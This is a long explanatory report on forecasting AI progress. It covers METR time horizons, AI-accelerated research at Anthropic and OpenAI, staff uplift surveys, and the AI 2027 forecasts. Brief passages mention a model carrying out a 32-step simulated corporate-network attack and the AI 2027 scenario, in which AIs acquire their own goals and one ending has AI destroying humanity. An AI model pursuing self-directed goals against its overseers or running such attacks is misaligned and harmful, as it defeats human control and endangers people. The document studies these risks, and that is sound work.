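The same data can therefore support both sides. At 50% success, agents at OpenAI improved almost as fast as METR's trend, but at 80% they hardly improved. This calculation uses only two points per curve, and the 80% horizons lie far below the shortest tasks in the data, so the 80% result is much less certain than the 50% result. The calculation supports Naam's observation that reliability has improved slowly, but it gives no reason to think that benchmarks create an illusion of progress on longer tasks.

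A shallow curve like October's can also arise if agents fail some tasks for reasons unrelated to the tasks' length. If one in ten tasks were impossible for any agent, correcting for this would raise the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26 and the 50% horizon from 2.2 hours to 3. Naam's adjustment serves the same purpose, and he says uncertainty about its size doesn't change his main conclusions.

An agent's success depends on the kind of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* also reports average success rates for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A single time horizon for "AI research"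 doesn't show these differences, and a company could automate the easiest kinds of work long before the average horizon reached a work month.

Some readers have taken Naam's data as evidence against short timelines in general. Richard Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* cites Naam's chart in reply to a critic who extrapolated METR's trend and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The chart is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that a week-long horizon means AI can replace an employee for a week, but a weaker one to someone who expects the length of tasks AI can complete to keep doubling every four or five months.

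### Far longer horizons on tasks that are easy to check

METR's tasks can also understate what models can do. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimates that the 50% horizon on some software projects was already between a month and several years on March 1, 2026. These projects need few new ideas, and their results are easy to test. Redwood puts the horizon on them at about 20 times what METR's tasks show, whereas it had previously expected about four times.

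This is because a model can write its own tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat until its budget runs out, so bad decisions do little lasting harm. The method works well for copying an existing program because the original shows what the copy should do. Redwood's author gave models two projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work and judged that the models had completed 3 to 12 months' worth. The code was low quality, and the models sometimes stopped early and needed a reminder to continue.

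The models made much less progress on a difficult AI research task with an equally clear measure of success. They achieved what a strong professional might have done in a few days to just over a week. They spent most of their effort on small adjustments and were poor at choosing which ideas to pursue.

Redwood also suggests that the horizon on easily checked tasks has begun to grow faster than exponentially. If a model can notice and correct all its mistakes, the length of a project stops being an obstacle, so each doubling becomes easier than the last. These results were one reason the author raised their estimated probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The author kept the exact tasks private, so others can't repeat the tests.

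These figures come from different models and dates, but they show how much a horizon depends on the tasks and the success rate:

| Tasks | Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Research at Google, late 2026 | 80% | About 9 minutes |
| Research at OpenAI, late 2026, adjusted by Naam | 80% | About 16 minutes |
| METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview | 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview | 50% | At least 16 hours |
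| Easily checked software projects, March 2026 | 50% | A month to several years |

Redwood and Naam disagree about companies' internal tasks. In the spring, Redwood thought models' horizons on such tasks were only two or three times shorter than on METR's and that the gap was not growing quickly. OpenAI's data suggest a larger gap. The 50% horizon for October, roughly 2.2 hours, is about an eighteenth of the work-week horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra, though differences in context could again account for much of that gap.

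Neither thinks most AI research resembles the easily checked projects. Redwood notes that research at AI companies usually requires expensive experiments or good judgment about which experiments to run. AIs with very long horizons on software tasks would speed up some parts of this research, such as building internal tools, until the remaining parts limited the overall pace.

### A separate horizon for cyber tasks

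METR has found similar exponential growth in time horizons in several fields outside software, but the lengths of the horizons differ greatly between fields. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Forecasters who worry about a particular danger therefore need a measurement from the field relevant to it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures a separate time horizon for cyber tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. That was slower than METR's recent trend for software, and the estimate predates the most capable models of 2026.

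Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI later found GPT-5.5 could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. This doesn't establish a 20-hour horizon, because one simulation can't show how often a model would succeed across many tasks of that length, and the 20 hours are an estimate, like most of the long task times in METR's set.

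## Measures of how much AI speeds up AI research

Extending METR's time horizon trend into 2027 assumes that progress will continue at its past pace, so the forecast will be too low if AI models help researchers build better models sooner. Most forecasts of AGI within a few years rely on this feedback, so forecasters want to know how strong it already is.

### From a faster worker to a faster model

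People use "speedup" for three different quantities. A worker's uplift is how much more she gets done with AI than without it. The speed of a research organization is how quickly it finishes projects. The pace of model improvement is how quickly capability rises from one model to the next.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines uplift by comparing AI tools with faster employees. A company has a fourfold uplift if it would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to lose them and have every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking.

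A twofold uplift makes models improve much less than twice as fast. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with staff working for six and waiting for experiments to finish for the other four. If AI doubles the speed of all the staff's work, the project takes 3 + 4 = 7 weeks, so the company does research 1.43 times as fast. Suppose also that its models were gaining 14 points a year on a capability index, 7 from research and 7 from growth in training compute. Research would now add 10 points a year and compute would still add 7, for a total of 17, about 1.2 times the old pace.

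| Worker's uplift | Speed of research | Pace of model improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| 12 | 2.22 | 1.61 |
| Unlimited | 2.50 | 1.75 |

The figure in the last row is limited because four weeks of waiting would remain even if the work were instant. The inputs are invented, and a company could do better if AI also chose more useful experiments or made them run faster.

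### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders rarely see how quickly a company's unreleased models improve. The most detailed independent study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. Four METR researchers worked on it with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for internal models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and its own analyses. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic ruled out some sensitive topics and withheld a few pieces of data.

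METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

This estimate depends heavily on the newest models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that Anthropic had not released, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's technical report on a public model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR got a higher figure because it included newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that the public models alone fit a different pattern, in which progress jumped once with Claude Mythos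 and otherwise continued at its old pace.

METR's overall conclusion is less precise than the index. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The team disagreed, though most members came to accept the doubling. They had thought a large acceleration was unlikely because research tends to get harder and progress depends heavily on compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

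METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup. If the effects add up, AI contributes 0.72 of the 0.9 increase over Anthropic's old pace, and without AI the company would still be moving at about 1.2 times that pace. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

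The 80% figure is a judgment, because nobody can observe the same company working without AI. It is also hard to reconcile with the example above, where staff would need a roughly sixtyfold uplift from AI for models to improve 1.72 times as fast. If METR is right, either Anthropic's researchers spend much less of their time waiting for experiments than the example assumes, or AI is improving the experiments too.

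METR lists several ways it could be overstating the acceleration. The AECI mostly covers tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates rose again recently, and the AECI has at times understated growth in models' real-world effects.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

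METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could black out anything not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public version also omits the detailed description of the data METR saw.

Readers can see the AECI result and METR's conclusions, but they can't check how METR divided the credit between AI and other causes. They also can't check its analysis of bottlenecks, which matters more for forecasts. METR saw no convincing sign that algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. If that is correct, the pace could keep rising. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it got more data, and says it may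 have missed some bottlenecks.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the reply of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy. He wrote that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to tell by how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, which Anthropic does not appear to have published by early December.

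Critics have objected to the missing evidence and to METR's ties to AI companies. Mother Jones quotes a skeptic who thinks the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. METR can study a company only if the company gives it access. One co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules to require a researcher in that position to step aside. It reported that none of its employees held shares in Anthropic, but some have close friends at AI companies.

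These ties are a reason for caution, but METR did contradict its host. It compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

A stronger objection comes from research that OpenAI published later in November on its own progress, with more data than Anthropic had allowed METR to release. On a measure similar to the AECI, OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate at which its models improve, even though its employees valued AI highly and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day. The public evidence does not establish whether Anthropic is getting much more out of AI than its closest competitor or heavy use of AI does less for the pace of model improvement than METR believes.

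### What workers report and what experiments find

Anthropic employees' own estimates are much higher than METR's. In a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview increased their output fourfold. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, according to The Decoder, and Redwood Research thought a real fourfold uplift was very unlikely. By October, in informal Slack polls, employees with access to the best internal model estimated their uplift at about twelvefold, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

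METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because an individual's gain differs from the company's. Even if every answer were accurate, a twelvefold uplift in the hypothetical company above would make models improve only 1.6 times as fast. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

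METR's own survey asked about value as well as speed. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers answered it between February and April 2026. METR (2026) reports that the median respondent felt three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. A person who makes three times as many charts in a day has not tripled the value of her work if she would previously have skipped the extra ones. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

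A controlled experiment gives reason to distrust such answers. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. With AI they took 19% longer, yet afterward they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The developers used the tools available at the time, so the trial is weak evidence about today's models, but it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI helped them.

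METR has found it hard to repeat the trial with newer tools because many developers no longer want to work without AI, and some held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without it. AI probably helps least on the tasks that remain, so a new trial would tend to underestimate the speedup.

Companies can also measure output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers added eight times as much code per day to its products and systems as they had in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a note by METR's Thomas Kwa, argues that the increase still implies an uplift of more than twofold for researchers, although others at METR disagree.

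A simple version of the argument uses a standard formula from economics:

research output = (code)^a × (other work)^(1 − a)

Here a is the importance of code to the research, on a scale from 0 to 1. If code grows eightfold and other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of 8^a. This factor is 2.8 if a is one half, 2 if a is one third and 1.7 if a is one quarter.

The formula assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, which is doubtful when models write long programs and code takes little effort to produce. In the discussion of Kwa's note, one reader wrote that coding agents let people test more product ideas, but that people find good ideas about as often as before. If so, much of the extra code goes into ideas that fail. Research may also depend on other work more than the formula assumes. If a researcher originally split her time evenly between coding and other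 work, and each piece of useful code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double her useful code. An eightfold increase would then mean that most of the new code adds little.

### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, but not how fast the work gets done. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so rating errors could affect the result.

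Benjamin Todd extrapolated the data and found that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The dates depend on which curve is fitted to the data. A straight line through 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August 2026 reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% in early 2028. An S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% by February 2027. Neither curve accounts for the likelihood that Anthropic handed over the easiest work first.

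The share of work AI does is not a direct measure of how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would take 74% as long, a speedup of 1.35. For the project to go twice as fast, most of the gain would have to come from AI helping people with the work they still lead. Consistent with this, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though they saw early signs that models would soon make larger contributions on their own.

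### OpenAI's perplexity series

Benchmark indexes combine everything that goes into a model, including its later training in reasoning. OpenAI has published a narrower measure that covers only pretraining. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that companies compare their models by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports the logarithm:

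log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

These are some of the values Pachocki gives, measured on OpenAI's internal code. The last column assumes he uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began solving open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
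| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

The differences look tiny, but Pachocki argues that major new abilities have appeared as the number fell. Nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which value. Nobody knows the lowest possible value either, because even a perfect model could not predict some text. Near that limit, the curve would flatten, but each small gain would matter more.

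thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the series barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It then fell steeply through 2026 to GPT-6.2, the generation that OpenAI released in November, and further still for an unreleased model. The flat stretch shows how much the measure leaves out, since OpenAI's reasoning models made large gains in those years without better pretraining.

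Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only "in a smaller part" to automation. He says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He thinks AI could conceivably produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, so the accounts for the two companies differ on both the cause and the size of the acceleration. Both could be right, because pretraining is only one part of improving a model.

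The shape of the curve may also be partly an artifact, a concern Toby Ord has raised. OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. It also changed the way its models split text into tokens after GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct the figures for this change, they could hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and its successors and make the later fall look more sudden. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports objections from competitors. Google DeepMind researchers point out that low perplexity doesn't make a model's answers accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief says that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. The series is therefore more useful for following OpenAI over time than for ranking it against Anthropic.

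### Thresholds and self-sustaining feedback

Both companies' safety policies refer to this kind of acceleration. OpenAI's 2025 framework rates its models for self-improvement by level. A model reaches the highest level if it acts as a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. A model rated below that level could still have doubled the pace of research, so a lower rating is little evidence of whether research has sped up. Anthropic's policy refers to "dramatic acceleration", and Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. McCandlish's promised report is supposed to give Anthropic's own view.

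Even if AI doubles the pace of research, the feedback may not sustain itself. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous one did. If each model also takes 1.8 times as much research to build as the last, it takes 1.8 ÷ 1.5 = 1.2 times as long. A gap of six months between models then grows to 7.2 months and then 8.6, and progress continues to speed up only if the company keeps adding people or compute. If each model takes only 1.3 times as much research as the last, the gap shrinks to 5.2 months and then 4.5, and progress continues to speed up without more people or compute.

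Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR wrote about a model of this feedback in July 2026, and in a September paper Cunningham and his coauthors judged that the loops were not yet self-sustaining. Consistent with that, METR concluded in its assessment of Anthropic two months later that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. But METR also saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, and if research is not getting much harder, a modest further increase in AI's contribution could make the loops self-sustaining.

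## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Project's later forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) introduced many people to the idea of AI speeding up its own development. It is a scenario, a detailed story about one way the future could go, in which a fictional company automates its research and builds superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within three years. It came out on April 3, 2025, with a numerical model in its supplements. The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, has since replaced that model. In December 2025, the project moved its forecast dates later, and it has moved them earlier three times since.

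### What the authors predicted

In the AI 2027 scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. In mid-2025, AI agents can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but they bungle many tasks. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. AI passes the human level in the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, while China steals the leading American model. The scenario has two endings, one in which AI destroys humanity by mid-2030 and one that is more hopeful.

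Kokotajlo's record was one reason people took the story seriously. In a 2021 essay, more than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted $100 million training runs and models that reason step by step. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance referred to *AI 2027* in an interview, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed it as fiction.

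The authors did not expect the story to come true in detail. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AIs would develop the particular goals they have in the story, because any specific guess about an AI's goals is likely to be wrong.

The title caused more confusion than the details. The forecasts published with the story were for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task a company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. *Comments on AI 2027* includes a reply from the group that sets out who expected what:

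| Forecaster | Median for a superhuman coder | Wrote the scenario? |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | No |
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | Yes |
| FutureSearch, a forecasting company | 2033 | No |

These forecasters all gave roughly 2027 as the most likely year, but their medians were later. FutureSearch explains its skepticism in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*. Its median was January 2032 under the assumptions of the AI Futures Project's model and November 2033 when it considered everything it knew.

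It is therefore wrong to say that the authors expected AGI in 2027, or that they have since been proved right or wrong. They are partly responsible for the confusion, since they chose the title and didn't add a note explaining that 2027 was their mode until November 2025. One critic warned that the public would consider the forecast a failure at the end of 2027, shortly before the authors thought the danger was most likely to arrive.

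The AI 2027 team wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would probably happen next, which could also have made it too fast. Suppose a story has three steps, and each has a 50% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking three. A writer who picks the most likely length for each step gets a total of three years. But the chance of finishing in exactly three years is only 12.5%, and the most likely total is five years, at 28.5%. The team says the finished timeline was nevertheless close to the years that most of its members individually thought most likely, which were around 2027 or 2028.

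### The first model and titotal's critique

The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* used two methods to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive. One extended METR's time horizon trend until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. The other forecast when models would saturate RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, then added time to close the remaining gaps between a high score and doing the job. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, an early posting of the same work, stresses that every version gave a substantial chance of a superhuman coder arriving in 2027.

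The blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the equations and the code. The main objection concerned the shape of the curve. The model gave a large probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, then:

time for n doublings = d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

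The total never exceeds 10 × d, however large n becomes. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. This makes the starting point almost irrelevant. As an example, the table gives the time needed to reach a horizon of one work year (2,000 hours).

| Horizon today | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 58 months | 34 months |
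| 15 seconds | 85 months | 39 months |

On the superexponential curve, a model with one-sixtieth of another model's time horizon is only five months behind it. The early date comes largely from the assumed shape of the curve, and measurements of today's models can do little to change it.

titotal argued that there was too little evidence for that shape and that the model's curves fitted past data poorly. If doublings are getting 10% shorter and now take 4.5 months, the one nine steps earlier should have taken about a year. METR's data up to March 2025 fitted a constant doubling time better. titotal also found that a graph the group had shared on social media did not match what its model typically produced.

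The group had an argument for the curve that did not depend on past data. An AI that can finish a one-year project probably needs few new skills to finish a two-year one, and an AI that can do everything people can do has an infinite horizon. This is a reasonable case for growth speeding up eventually, but it doesn't show when the speedup would begin or why each doubling should take 10% less time than the last.

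The AI Futures Project accepted several of titotal's points and paid a $500 bounty for them. It agreed that the graph was unrepresentative and withdrew one of its arguments for superexponential growth, which concerned the gap between public and internal models. It also accepted that its RE-Bench forecast was inconsistent with its time horizon forecast. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that some of the criticisms helped the group build its next model, but defends the original model's main conclusion.

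Time horizons have since grown about as fast as the disputed curve implied. They doubled 5.3 times in a little over 18 months, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025 to the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In the example, the superexponential curve would have needed 19 months for that growth, and the curve with a constant doubling time would have needed 24. The group was right about the speed, but titotal's objection to the curve's shape still stands because a constant doubling time of three and a half months fits just as well. METR also changed its tasks between the two measurements.

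### How the AI Futures Model works

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues released on December 31, 2025, simulates a company's research instead of only extending a trend. At its center is effective compute, training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The simulation repeats a loop:

1. More effective compute produces a more capable AI.
2. The AI takes over more of the coding, so researchers can set up experiments faster. The number they can run still depends on how many chips they have.
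3. The AI also develops research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments and learning from them.
4. Better experiments lead to better algorithms, which raise effective compute.

Lifland estimates that the best researchers get about four times as much progress out of the same experiments as a median researcher. For example, automating coding might let a company with median research taste go from 100 experiments a month to 150 before it runs out of chips, which would make research 1.5 times as fast. Giving the AI a top researcher's taste as well would make research 6 times as fast as it was originally. In the model, the acceleration therefore begins with full automation of coding, and most of the speedup comes later.

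Three milestones mark the AI's progress through the loop:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | The company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | The AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

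None of these definitions requires a benchmark score, so outsiders may find it hard to tell when a company has met one. The AC definition is also less demanding than the superhuman coder definition, so forecast dates for the two are hard to compare directly.

Whether progress keeps speeding up after AC depends on whether each improvement in algorithms makes the next one come sooner, even as research gets harder. The forecasting model at first left out the time a company needs to train a new AI system before it can benefit from a better algorithm. The group added this delay in August 2026, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

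### Later dates, then earlier ones

The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less in the years before AC. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, gives May 2031 as the model's central date for AC and July 2034 for superintelligence. It attributes the delay to shortages of power, data centers and chips, but these were not the main reason the group gave.

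The authors' own forecasts changed less than the model's because they had never fully trusted the old model. With Lifland's settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but his personal median was 2030. He had added time for mistakes and limitations in the model that he couldn't identify, and he now thinks that was wise.

In April 2026, the group reversed direction and moved its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo adopted a shorter doubling time for METR's horizons. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered his estimate of the horizon AC requires, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, the lower requirement alone brings AC forward by about six months.

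Kokotajlo's mid-2028 forecast depended on doublings becoming faster, the kind of assumption titotal had criticized. The longest 80% horizon then was about 1.5 hours. If "one year" means 2,000 working hours, reaching it takes 10.4 doublings, which at a constant four months each gives September 2029, more than a year later than his forecast. The group also considered evidence such as the revenue of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which had passed $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release.

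### Anchoring the forecast to uplift

By August the AI Futures Project wanted to depend less on time horizons, because it was unclear which horizon corresponds to AC and because people disagree about how fast doublings will speed up, which can change the date enormously. It added two other ways to estimate the effective compute needed for AC, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue. Each author chose how to weight the three methods.

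The group prefers coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group tracks the gain, which is uplift minus 1, and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of 5 months for the gain (uplift minus 1). The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so AC arrives in May 2028. The other rows change one input at a time.

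| Change | Months until AC | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| The gain doubles every 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| AC requires an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The full model's middle estimate for the uplift at AC was 32, but using it changes the date by only four months. Disagreement about what AC requires therefore matters much less than it does with time horizons. Today's uplift matters more, and the evidence for it is poor. METR tried to repeat its developer trial and found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which it considers too low. Anthropic's employees put the uplift at about 4. With an uplift of 1.04, the simple model's date for AC would be spring 2030.

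The doubling time comes mainly from the same employees. Their estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain (the amount above 1) grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos was better than Anthropic's usual trend predicted. Kokotajlo chose 5 months after consulting researchers who had the impression that growth was slower. The doubling time is unaffected if employees always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, but it would be too short if they exaggerated more as the models improved.

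The leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The revenue method extends this pattern to estimate the revenue of a company that has just reached AC. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers, so it measures coding ability less directly than uplift does.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him almost the same date, and became slightly more confident as a result. The agreement is weak support for that date, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and the group admits that its members may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their views. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, lowered the probabilities from his version of the model because he considered them overconfident. It gave AC a 70% chance by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035,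 which he reduced to 60% and 80%.

Since the August update, all members have also forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as technology allows. Previously, some had forecast what would actually happen, while others had assumed that nobody would slow AI down. Part of the difference between early and recent forecasts may therefore come from this change in assumptions.

### Checking the scenario against events

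A scenario with dates can be checked by comparing its pace with that of real events, which a median forecast doesn't allow. If events take ten months to reach a point that the scenario reaches in eight, they are moving at 80% of its pace. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, found that almost everything predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September and described progress as only about a month behind. But the scenario was only six months old, so a one-month delay meant that events were moving at about 83% of its pace.

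In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as AI 2027 predicted. In August it raised the estimate to 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. The estimate may have risen partly because the group dropped expired predictions, including those about training compute in late 2025. AI 2027 gives its Agent-1 model 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

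| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Revenue of the leading company | 80% of the prediction in the February review, later above it |
| Coding automation in early 2026 | Close |
| Chinese models about six months behind | Close, with a gap of about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Speedup of AI research | 17% of the prediction in the February review |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
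| Leading company secure against criminal gangs and insiders | Behind |
| AI becomes a major public concern | The group's largest error |

In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a critic argued that the 65% average came mostly from benchmark scores and data center construction, not from what AI was doing in the real world, and pointed to the 17% for uplift. A member of the group replied that revenue had since passed the story's projection, which is good evidence that customers find the models useful. The shortfall in uplift still mattered most for the forecast, because the story's intelligence explosion happens when AI speeds up research. Part of that shortfall arose because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began.

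Kokotajlo also forecasts from this pace. At 75% of the story's pace, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This assumes that events will keep lagging the story by the same proportion, which is doubtful because the story speeds up sharply near the end, and a company slightly behind on the cause of that acceleration could reach it years late.

### The November 2026 update

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, changed the group's view of how much AI was speeding up research. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues used METR's figures for how much progress had accelerated, and how much of that was due to AI, to conclude that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. That would put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

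Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, all the authors now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo expected SAR soonest, giving it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, while Lifland's median was about 2030.

| Method | Data or assumption | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste | Recent pace at Anthropic | July or September 2027 |
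| Extend employees' estimates of their uplift | Anthropic surveys | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research at each level of automation | Anthropic's own ratings | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speedup per index point | METR's estimate, with or without Anthropic surveys | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simplified model | Better software alone can sustain an explosion | During 2027 |
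| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of the simple methods ignore any further speedup from automation, so they could underestimate how fast AI will progress. The method based on the employees' estimates could overestimate it if those estimates are inflated.

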